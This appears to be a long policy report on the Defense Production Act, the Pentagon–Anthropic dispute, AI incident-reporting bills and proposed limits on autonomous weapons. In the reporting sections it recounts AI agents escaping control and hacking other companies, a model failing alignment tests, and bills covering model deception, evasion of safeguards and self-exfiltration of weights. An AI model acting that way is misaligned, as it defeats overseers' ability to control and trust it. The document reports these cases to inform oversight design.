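The original act of 1950 had seven titles, of which three remain. Congress let the other four lapse in 1953, including one that allowed the government to requisition private property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

| Part | What it allows | Use on AI and related technology |
|---|---|---|
| Title I | Priority for defence orders; compulsory acceptance of contracts; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Routine software purchases; Hegseth's threat against Anthropic |
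| Title III | Loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production | Biden's 2023 support for makers of circuit boards and advanced chip packaging |
| Title VII | Information gathering; voluntary agreements between companies, with protection from antitrust suits | Biden's 2023 reporting order for AI developers |

Most uses of Title I of the Defense Production Act are uncontroversial. An agency gives a contract a priority rating under Commerce Department rules, and the company must fill that order before its unrated ones. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this the act's "workhorse".

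The rest of Title I goes further, letting the president "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it, and allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, whom Rozenshtein cites.

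The president must also find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence before controlling its general distribution in the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) presents this finding as a condition on Title I in general, but the statute's wording requires it only for that kind of control. An order for one model for one customer would probably not need the finding.

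### How long the act will last

As of early December 2026, the Defense Production Act (DPA) is in force, but only until December 11. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for a few months at a time. The latest renewal was part of a stopgap funding law enacted on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The draft text, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), changed only the act's expiry date. Another stopgap is the most likely way to keep the government open after December 11, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). It would renew the DPA only if Congress again added a clause extending the act.

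If the act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority-rated contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone, though they can arguably place new orders under contracts that already have a rating. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that a few sections never expire, including those on voluntary agreements and on protecting companies from liability when they obey an order. The main power to compel does expire.

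Congress may also narrow that power. In April the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act until 2031 and let the president use Title I priorities only to address a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The restriction would be weaker than it seems, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves and have kept dozens in force at once. In July the House added a renewal through 2031 to its defence bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*, but Congress has not enacted the renewal.

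### From reports to threats

Biden was the first president to use the act on frontier AI developers. In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful general-purpose models. The reports had to cover training, security, who held the model weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's behaviour) and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* identifies section 705 in Title VII as the main legal basis for the requirement, and says Commerce was requiring reports by late January 2024.

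Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of an industry, and had last surveyed AI in 1994. Republicans and some industry groups objected that the DPA was about production, not restriction. According to the institute's memo, that objection is weak, though a continuing duty to report in peacetime was unusual. Trump later rescinded the order. Biden's use of the DPA makes it harder for a company to argue that the law doesn't cover AI at all, but requiring a company to answer questions is a much smaller demand than requiring it to sell.

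Hegseth's threat in February to make Anthropic supply Claude went even further. Experts told the Associated Press that using the act this way would be unprecedented. Senator Elizabeth Warren said Congress did not pass the act so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by February 27, and Hegseth turned to the supply-chain designation instead.

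Rozenshtein found the two threats hard to reconcile. A DPA order would be based on the premise that national defence needs Anthropic's technology badly enough to compel its supply, while a designation would be based on the premise that the technology is too risky to buy. The government could answer that depending on an unreliable supplier is itself the risk, so it makes sense to force deliveries while looking for a replacement. That answer is consistent with the broad reading of section 4713 that the D.C. Circuit later adopted, under which a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive. It is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because an official who thought Anthropic might tamper with Claude would be unlikely to order the company's engineers to retrain it.

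### Delivering a model the company already sells

Title I works well for the government if the Pentagon accepts a company's usage policy and places a priority-rated order for a model the company already sells to the government. The company already makes the product, and the president only has to consider the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

The company's best argument from the text is that the act lets the government compel a company to accept contracts for the purpose of assuring priority, and a company that refuses to deal with the Pentagon at all is arguably not putting anyone else ahead of it. The government would probably win this argument, because a company that turns the Pentagon away while serving banks and hospitals is in practice giving them priority, since AI customers compete for scarce computing capacity.

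The government could still lose over whether the company already supplies what was ordered. Under the Commerce rules, a company may reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless Commerce directs otherwise. Anthropic delivered Claude Gov to run where Anthropic could not access it, so another copy on the same terms would be an existing product. If the Pentagon ordered OpenAI to hand over its model without the cloud service and safety software around it, OpenAI could reply that it has never supplied its model that way. The same order might therefore be lawful against one developer and doubtful against another. The rules also let companies reject some orders for things they make only for their own use, which might protect a model that a company has never released.

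The company receives its usual price and may not charge the government more than it charges for comparable unrated orders. If the order delays other customers, the act protects the company from their claims for damages. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a company that receives its normal price would struggle to show that it is owed more. A First Amendment objection would also be weak, because the company would be selling the same product on its usual terms.

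The government's practical case for compelling a supplier is strongest when the supplier wants to leave in the middle of an operation. A priority order could have given Hegseth a legal basis for demanding that Anthropic keep serving the department during the phase-out, though the company had offered to help with a transition.

### Delivering it without the usage policy

Rozenshtein thought Hegseth was most likely demanding Claude without Anthropic's contractual limits. The government's best argument is that removing those limits changes the terms of sale but not the product, because the model has the same weights and abilities under any contract. The argument applies particularly well to Claude Gov, since no software enforced Anthropic's two prohibitions and an order would have changed only the contract. If the priority power did not cover such an order, the government could turn to the allocation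 power, which has broad language about conditions.

Anthropic would answer that its limits are part of what it sells, and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. The Commerce rules give this argument some support, because they let a company reject a buyer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". But Commerce can override this ground for refusal too, so it gives little protection against a determined administration.

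The company has a better answer to the allocation argument. Allocating something ordinarily means dividing a limited supply among the people who want it, as the government did with copper. The Pentagon could already buy as much Claude as it liked but lacked permission for two uses. If a court read "conditions" broadly enough to cover that permission, the president could rewrite any contract term in any industry. Under the major questions doctrine, judges tend to doubt that Congress grants such sweeping powers in vague language. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently relied on the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

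The government would reply that the doctrine is a poor fit for a statute openly meant to direct industry for defence. Rozenshtein quotes another lawyer, Charlie Bullock, who thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", and suggests that the breadth of the allocation language arguably favours the government. That seems right on the text alone. But the history of the power counts against the government, and a judge might well give that history more weight because there are so few modern cases.

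The price would be harder to set than for an ordinary order. Anthropic has no price for an unrestricted Claude, but a court could look at what its competitors charge for models sold on any-lawful-use terms. Takings law generally compensates an owner for the value of what the government took, not for business lost as a result. Anthropic would therefore probably get nothing for customers or staff who left over the deal, though that loss may matter most to it.

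The government has the stronger argument on free speech, at least if the order stands alone. Anthropic would not have to say anything or change any of Claude's answers, and could still criticise the Pentagon publicly. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), when it upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities unless they gave military recruiters equal access to campus. It stressed that law schools could still protest against the military's policies. Retaliation is a more promising claim for the company. If an order came soon after a company had attacked the Pentagon in the press, it could argue that the order was punishment, as Anthropic successfully argued about the section 3252 designation.

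### Retraining it to remove refusals

The Pentagon would have to demand a different model to get rid of refusals that a company has trained into its existing one, because dropping the usage policy does not remove them.

The government has several arguments for using the act to compel changes to a model. The act's definition of "services" covers work on the development of a critical technology item, which could include retraining. Baker notes that agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency read the act as letting them order products a company doesn't ordinarily make. The best precedent is from 2020, when the first Trump administration used the act to order ventilators from General Motors, a car company. AI developers also routinely adapt their models for particular customers. Claude Gov is a less restrictive version of Claude, so the government could argue that making a model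 refuse less is a service Anthropic already performs.

Baker counters that if Congress had wanted to make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly, and it didn't. The ventilator order is weaker support than it looks, because General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a partner and never challenged the government's authority in court. And a company that has adapted its model in ways it agrees with has not thereby offered to make changes it has publicly rejected.

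Rozenshtein compares retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one of those requests because the government wanted an authority that "Congress chose not to confer". The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, an old statute that fills gaps in court procedure. The government's position would be stronger under the DPA, because Congress wrote it to compel companies. Still, the Apple cases suggest that judges are reluctant to make a company build something at odds with its own product. On the DPA alone, the company seems to have the better argument.

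The First Amendment objection is also strongest here, though how strong is uncertain. A company could argue that its choices about what a model will and won't say are editorial, like a newspaper's, and that an order to remove refusals compels it to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far this goes. The government could reply that a model sorting intelligence reports on a secret network is a tool, and that no listener would take its output for Anthropic's opinion. That argument is stronger for a model that ranks satellite images than for one that writes advice. If a court found compelled speech, the government would probably have to show that it had no less intrusive option, which would be difficult now that several other developers supply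 models for any lawful use.

An order might not produce a usable model. Title I excludes contracts of employment, so the government could direct the company but not stop its engineers from resigning. The Pentagon would also have to test the model for hidden flaws, because its developer would have been forced to make it.

The government might avoid these problems by demanding the weights and having another contractor retrain the model. The company would not have to make anything it objected to, but the demand would come much closer to a taking. The weights of a frontier model are among its developer's most valuable trade secrets, and the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. A court would have to value something that developers rarely sell. The company would also point out that Congress gave the president a power to requisition property in 1950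 and let it expire three years later. If Title I already allowed the government to take whatever it needed, Congress would not have needed that separate power.

A company that wilfully disobeyed such an order would commit a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI developer, but the prison term might concern its executives. Rozenshtein expects a company to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. That would work if the government had demanded a change to a contract term, which the parties could restore later. It would help less once the company had delivered a retrained model or its weights, so the company would have to request the restraining order before delivering them.

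### Money, agreements and ownership

The threat of compulsion may matter more than its use. Baker observes that the government can sometimes get its way through consultation just because it may have the power to compel. The threat to use the DPA did not get the government its way with Anthropic, and there is no good public evidence that it changed any other developer's contract.

Title III lets the government influence companies more gently, by attaching conditions to funding. The second Trump administration has interpreted national defence broadly when spending these funds. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. A subsidy for AI computing capacity would be no harder to justify. However, a company could decline the money,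 and the richest developers would probably need it least.

Competitors that jointly refuse to sell unless the buyer accepts certain limits risk an antitrust suit. Title VII of the Defense Production Act could in principle help AI companies, because section 708 gives them a defence if they act under a voluntary agreement that the president has approved. Developers could use such an agreement to set common safety standards, but not to resist the Pentagon's demands, since the president would have to approve the terms.

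The government can also buy part of a supplier. Washington Technology's *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has taken stakes that include $400 million in a rare-earths producer and $1 billion in the rocket-motor business of L3Harris. A shareholder with votes or a board seat could press a company to change its usage policy without issuing a legal order or giving public reasons that a court could review. Even a shareholder without either might have influence if the company hoped for more investment.

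The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed limits in its version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027:

- the Pentagon's new equity account could invest only in critical minerals, materials and chemicals, and in batteries;
- each investment could be no more than $500 million, and no more than 40 percent of all equity investment in the company;
- the secretary would have to certify that the Pentagon holds no board seat, voting power or option to get a seat;
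- the Pentagon would have to notify Congress of its investments and check for conflicts of interest before paying.

The list of sectors would bar this account from investing in AI developers. The cap would matter less for the largest developers. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $380 billion, so $500 million would have bought about 0.13 percent of the company. A smaller developer, or one short of cash, would be much easier to influence. The Senate limits would not bind other departments, such as the Commerce Department, which arranged the government's stake of roughly 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. The House committee's DPA bill would separately set terms for equity investments under the DPA.

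The Institute for Law & AI also lists the International Emergency Economic Powers Act among the more promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier models. The Act covers dealings in which a foreign country or national has an interest. It might let a president restrict an American developer's foreign sales or foreign investors, but it probably would not let a president force the developer to serve the Pentagon.

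## What must AI companies tell the Pentagon, and who tests their models?

Forcing a company to deliver a model would not reveal the model's flaws to the Pentagon. The developer knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, and it controls the security of the weights. The Pentagon's testers can miss problems they don't think to look for. Congress has ordered the department to write rules on AI security and testing, but many are not yet due or not public. No federal statute appears to require AI companies in general to tell the Pentagon when a model behaves dangerously, and Congress spent much of 2026 considering whether one should.

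### What the seller knows and the buyer doesn't

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, announced that somebody had hacked it. According to the commentator Zev Shalev, OpenAI took at least a week to work out that its own AI agents were responsible. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their programs escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

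In a second case, in September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI designed those tests, ran them and decided what counted as failing, so a customer would have had no independent way to know the result.

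A duty to report would help when the company knows something the Pentagon doesn't, as in September. It would do little when the company has also missed the problem, because finding it takes better monitoring or an outside tester.

Pentagon procurement rules already require many contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours if they affect military information on the contractors' systems. But the theft of a commercial model's weights might not count, because the weights need not contain military information, and a model deceiving its testers is not a cyber incident. The four agreements of July 2025 also had the companies forecast the risks of their future models, which is useful but doesn't amount to reporting what an existing model has done.

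### What Congress has already ordered

The defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, imposes several relevant duties, and President Trump added another in NSPM-11. Almost all of them fall on the Pentagon.

| Source | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline | Public sign of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on AI security | Mid-June 2026 | None apparent |
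| Section 1513 | Write a security framework for AI contractors and apply it to them | Status update to Congress by June 16, 2026 | None apparent; the update need not be public |
| Section 1533 | Create a standard way to assess AI models, then assess the major systems | June 1, 2027 for the framework; January 1, 2028 for the assessments | Not yet due |
| Section 1535 | Set up the AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026; report to Congress by January 31, 2027 | None by June 30, 2026 |
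| NSPM-11 | Develop standard methods for testing AI, with other agencies | October 3, 2026 | None apparent |

The policy under section 1512 must cover staff training, threats specific to AI and security throughout a system's life, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). The policy governs the department's own conduct.

Section 1513 matters more to the companies. Its framework must cover dangers such as disloyal employees, poisoned training data and tampering by an adversary. The Pentagon must then amend its procurement rules, "or take other similar action", to apply the resulting practices to contractors that develop or host AI. Until it does, the section binds no company. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out that the department must also weigh the security benefits against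 the drawbacks of slowing AI down. They doubt how rigorous that weighing will be, because Hegseth's January strategy emphasises speed.

Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, similarly thinks the section 1533 assessments may focus less on safety than the statute suggests. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to assess models, because a statute imposes it, but the Board might be able to waive the internal rules for doing so.

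The schedule for section 1533 is also slow. A model that arrives this month under Hegseth's 30-day target could be obsolete before the first assessment is due in January 2028. The duty to assess covers only "major" systems, which have at least 500 users a year in the department. Models on GenAI.mil easily pass that threshold, but a model that a small cell uses to plan cyber attacks might not, although it could do far more damage. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress ask how the department will assess these smaller systems. Section 6603 separately requires intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI.

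The AI Futures Steering Committee has a longer-term task. It must write a policy for evaluating and governing advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It must also forecast where the technology and America's adversaries are heading. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are supposed to lead the committee. They are the right people for the job, but they have other duties, and Congress gave the committee no staff or budget. Congress required it to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth in March for a briefing on the department's plans. The committee will exist until the end of 2027, but it does not have to report to Congress after January.

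### S. 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656; U.S. Senate, 2026) on June 2. The bill would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its agreements with frontier AI developers. New agreements would need the clause starting 30 days after enactment. The Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing agreements, though many suppliers would first have to agree to the change.

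A company would have 72 hours after discovery to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including a model's own attempt to copy its weights out;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information about a model, for instance through an employee;
- a compromise in the supply chain that could affect the Pentagon's model;
- poisoning of training data, or tampering with safety filters, monitoring or tests.

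A company would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior". The second category, which is the bill's new idea, includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and a material increase in a model's ability to mount cyber attacks, if the company has not already disclosed them. The seven days would start when the company discovers behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance lists or that "a reasonable person" would probably consider material. A company therefore couldn't delay reporting by declining to decide whether a problem was serious.

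The clause would apply to any model the contractor develops, even one it has never sold to the military, which seems right because a flaw in an experimental model may well reappear in the next product. The clause would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's week of confusion began on July 16, the company would have had to report the break-in as unauthorised autonomous action by around July 30, or a few days earlier if the agents had tried to reach stored model weights. The Pentagon would then have had another seven days to tell Congress. Three weeks is not fast, but it is better than relying on the victim to announce the break-in.

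S. 4656 defines a "frontier" model as one that the secretary of defense designates as significant for national security. This is a weakness, because a secretary who disliked the law could designate very few models, and the companies behind the rest would owe no reports. The same section defines reportable behaviour very broadly. It covers material improvements in cyber operations, which nearly every new frontier model shows over the last one, and AI research, for which developers routinely use their models. Companies might respond by disclosing everything they expect of a model before its release, so that they would need to report only surprises. That would be a good outcome if the Pentagon had people to read the disclosures.

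The bill would also require testing for "high-consequence" uses. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically, reviewed its legality, documented its known failures and arranged to monitor it after deployment. These uses include recommending targets, so software like Maven, which currently seems to need no special approval, would need this confirmation. The Pentagon would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first deploying a system for each category of use, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

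The same bill would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, limit how it is used to profile Americans, and prohibit most offensive autonomous weapons unless Congress approved them by name. The Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill To Regulate The Pentagon's Use* (2026) puts these limits first, but Congress could pass a reporting duty without them.

In Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military policy, a critic named González questions who would give the approvals. The bill leaves the choice of official to the secretary, who could choose Emil Michael, a strong advocate of military AI. The objection is fair, because an official who wants a system in use quickly is a poor judge of whether the tests were hard enough.

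### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October Gillibrand joined Banks, a Republican, on a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting regulations for companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. Vincent reports that these companies would have to tell the department about their security practices, who has access to model weights and training, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.

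As in the earlier bill, a company would have 72 hours to report a theft of model weights and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour. But the seven days would start only when the company discovered that the issue was material. If an engineer saw a model deceive a tester, a committee might take a month to decide that it mattered, and the seven days would not start until then. The regulations could close this gap by setting a deadline for the decision, though S. 4656 handles the problem better.

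The $100 million threshold spares small suppliers, who might otherwise need to hire lawyers before selling to the military. But it is a rough measure of danger, because a small developer's model could be just as useful to a thief, and a contract's size is a poor guide to how the military uses the product. The July 2025 agreements had ceilings above the threshold, so whether they were covered could depend on whether the regulations counted a contract's ceiling or the money the Pentagon spent.

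Banks's main reason for the bill is espionage. He told Vincent that adversaries are trying to steal American technology and "exploit any weak link", and Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs* notes his particular concern about Chinese nationals who work at those labs. Gillibrand's reason is that the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without guardrails. A shared concern about theft may be the easiest way to get a duty to report bad behaviour through Congress. The risk is that officials will write the regulations mostly about personnel security and give less attention to the questions about how the model behaves.

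### The House programme

The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* proposed a department-wide programme to collect reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities once the Pentagon has a model. The programme would cover all AI, not just frontier models.

An incident would include any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm, went outside its approved limits or seriously reduced a mission's performance. It would also include near misses, from which investigators learn a lot in aviation safety. The Pentagon would have to classify each report as needing a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, it would have to write a plan to fix the system and check that the fix was in place before using the system further.

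The draft requires "prompt" reporting but sets no deadline in hours. Unlike S. 4656, it would protect service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors who report problems in good faith. The department could not punish them or take action against their contracts "on the basis of that report alone". The word "alone" could still let an official act against them by citing a second reason. But people who fear for their careers or contracts tend to keep quiet, so some protection is probably essential.

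The House and Senate ideas fit together fairly well, since the developer would report what it learned in its laboratory and the military would report what went wrong in use. A company such as Anthropic, which cannot see how the military uses its model, could also learn from the military's reports if the Pentagon shared them. The House draft calls for "dissemination of lessons learned, as appropriate", which doesn't guarantee that developers would receive them.

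None of these proposals had become law by December 8, when the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the fiscal 2027 defence bill. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House and Senate each released a version that day.

### Who would use the reports?

Under S. 4656, company reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering. The secretary would pass them to the contracting officer, the CDAO, the chief information officer, the acquisition under secretary, the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command. The armed services committees would get a notice, but the bill does not mention the intelligence committees. The list of report recipients also omits the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses whether military equipment works in realistic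 conditions, though the secretary could add it.

Congress created that office in 1983 because it did not trust the officials who buy weapons to judge them. The director answers to the secretary and reports to Congress every year. A major weapon generally can't go into full production until the director has reported on its tests. Frontier models mostly fall outside this system, because the Pentagon buys them as commercial software or prototypes, not as major weapons.

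The office also has much less capacity than it once did. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader). He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and expected the change to save more than $300 million a year. His argument has some merit, since the military services run most of their own tests. But a service that wants a system has a reason to test it leniently, and an office of 46 people that also oversees ships, aircraft and missiles will struggle to keep up with models that change every few months. The office in charge of responsible AI was also short of staff.

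The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the House text of December 8, has a section on the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. Another section would create a repository of test facilities and regional test hubs. These measures could help, but people who understand frontier models are probably scarcer than places to test them. Without such people, the Pentagon might collect many reports and still rely on the companies to explain them.

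### The burden, and the danger of collecting secrets

Suppliers have reason to worry about the compliance burden. Frontier developers often change their models and staff, so a company could have to revise its answers several times between certifications. A knowingly false certification could also lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, which would encourage long, cautious filings. But California and New York have already enacted transparency rules for frontier AI, so the largest developers should already have many of the necessary processes.

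Ownership of the information is another concern. In October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) opposed provisions that would presume the government has broad rights to a contractor's technical data unless the contractor proves otherwise. A company that feared losing control of its trade secrets would put as little as possible in a report.

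Some lawmakers prefer voluntary methods. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a proposal by Representative Jackson of Texas, would have the Pentagon issue nonbinding guidance on insider threats. Another bill, which Capitol Releases describes, would protect AI companies from antitrust suits when they share information about threats with each other. Such sharing could spread a warning faster than a report to the government. But a company could still keep an embarrassing failure to itself, and buyers most need a rule for that case.

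The reports would be worth stealing, because the two Senate bills would together give the department descriptions of unfixed vulnerabilities, accounts of how attackers got in and information about who can reach the weights of every major American model. A foreign intelligence service could use the information about access to choose whom to bribe. S. 4656 requires the secretary to set up procedures to protect the information, but it also requires the information to be shared widely. It might be safer to keep the technical details at the NSA centre and give everyone else a summary. The bill also doesn't limit what Cyber Command may do with a reported flaw, and a command that attacks foreign networks could have a reason to keep secret a flaw that the public would want fixed.

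Companies may worry most about how the Pentagon would respond to a report. Under S. 4656, a report that a model had deceived its testers would go first to the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael, who wrote the risk memo against Anthropic. Under the D.C. Circuit's broad reading of section 4713, an honest report could become evidence for excluding the company that submitted it. The government could fairly answer that it must be free to stop using a model it has just learned is dangerous. Congress could allow that and still forbid the department to base a wider exclusion on a prompt, good-faith report, unless the department had other evidence of wrongdoing.

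## What limits on military AI has Congress considered and enacted?

Congress has not banned any military use of AI so far. The fiscal 2026 defence act had nearly two dozen AI provisions, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but many are meant to speed up adoption, and others direct the Pentagon to write its own standards. The closest thing to a limit on use is the fiscal 2025 policy statement that AI "should" not weaken nuclear safeguards.

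In 2026 several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, tried to write firmer limits on military AI into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a version of their ideas in its draft defence bill for fiscal 2027. Negotiators released a compromise text of that bill on December 8, but the committee's limits remain proposals unless Congress enacts them.

### The bills compared

Senators introduced two long bills on June 8. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (RAIDA, S. 4707) came from Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the senior Democrats on the defence spending subcommittee and the Armed Services Committee respectively. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act, S. 4697) came from Adam Schiff. The table compares both with the current rules.

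| | Rule today | Coons-Reed bill | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force | "Appropriate levels of human judgment"; senior officials approve most autonomous weapons twice | A ban on lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment"; staff must "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons | A designated commander keeps "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control"; a drone that loses contact may not pick new targets |
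| Nuclear launch | A policy statement with no penalty | AI may not make the decision to launch | No removing people from steps that inform or carry out the president's decision |
| Domestic surveillance | General surveillance law, with no special rule for AI | No tracking or profiling of people in the United States without a warrant, except under "applicable provisions of law" | No location tracking without a court order or other legal requirement, even with bought data; no inferring religion, politics or emotions |
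| Waivers and exceptions | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases | An official can waive the updated legal review in a conflict; unmonitored weapons need a safety finding and no committee objection | No waiver clause, but broad exemptions |
| Enforcement | Internal discipline; Congress hears about waivers | Yearly reports to Congress until 2037 | The secretary must stop using systems that fail a review; reports twice a year |

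Congress also considered Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act (S. 4113) and a bill from Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the committee mostly followed Coons and Reed but took substantial portions from the Kelly-Subramanyam bill. It also describes the committee's protections against domestic surveillance as less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

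### Would "appropriate levels of human judgment" forbid anything?

Writing the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law would probably change very little on its own. Directive 3000.09 already uses the phrase without defining it. The Coons-Reed bill divides it into two levels, based on how dangerous the weapon is. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to life, and at level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. The levels do not specify what a person must decide, how much time the decision needs or what information the person should see. An official who now considers a weapon's human role appropriate could go on doing so.

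The duty to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons could change more. The directive lets senior officials approve a weapon that selects and attacks targets without anyone monitoring it. The Coons-Reed bill would let the secretary use such a weapon only after finding it safer and more reliable than approved alternatives that a person supervises continuously. He would also have to notify the defence committees of Congress and wait 30 days, and any one of those committees could object. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, a summary of the bill by Coons and Reed (2026), describes a manual override that lasts until AI is about as reliable as "manned systems". The bill itself is stricter because it requires the unmonitored weapon to be better than the alternatives.

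The provision for a committee objection may not survive a legal challenge. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one house of Congress could not overturn an executive decision by itself, and presidents have since treated similar committee powers as invalid. If a court struck down only that provision, the secretary would still have to make the safety finding and notify Congress, but could then proceed.

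One of the main military reasons for wanting autonomy is that an attack drone that can choose its own targets keeps working when an enemy jams its radio link. Directive 3000.09 lets the Pentagon field such a drone after senior review. The Coons-Reed bill would generally require a person to monitor it, so the Pentagon would need the bill's special exception. Schiff's bill is stricter and would let a drone that lost contact attack only targets that an operator had already selected. Gillibrand's S. 4656 is stricter still and would ban most offensive autonomous weapons.

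Schiff's proposal would also require "control", a stricter term than "judgment". But the designated commander would be the highest-ranking officer with authority over the weapon, and could be accountable for a "class of engagements". That officer might be a general who approved a type of attack weeks earlier and never saw the target. The rule would identify who is accountable for a strike without ensuring that anyone had examined it.

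### Who reviews a weapon, and how often?

The Coons-Reed bill is weaker than the current directive in one respect. The directive's two senior reviews each need three officials to agree. The bill would give both reviews to the under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, who would only have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. The Pentagon could keep its fuller process, but the bill would not require it. The committee may have fixed this, since the Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as codifying the directive's review process.

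Under the Coons-Reed bill, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". These terms suit a frontier model less well than a missile with a new battery, because a developer may replace the whole model several times in three years, and two versions with similar test scores can fail in different ways. Schiff's proposal would require a new review for any material change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets.

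Another Coons-Reed clause looks like a drafting mistake. It lets the under secretary "temporarily waive" the updated legal review "for longer than one year" in a conflict or for a compelling national interest. The intended limit may have been one year, but the waiver as written has no upper limit.

Neither bill clearly covers software such as Maven that recommends targets to officers. The Coons-Reed reviews apply to any "artificial intelligence capability", which would include such software, but they exempt systems "that are not weapon systems". Schiff's bill covers AI that recommends or ranks targets, but only if it is part of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The Pentagon already argues that targeting software is not a weapon, and it could make the same argument here.

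Schiff's proposal would require records of the data behind each target, the system's reasoning and what its operators did, in enough detail for investigators to reconstruct the decision. The committee adopted a similar duty. In a case like the strike on the school in Minab, such records could show whether software had proposed a target and how long an officer spent on it, but only if the law treated that software as part of the weapon.

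### The surveillance wording

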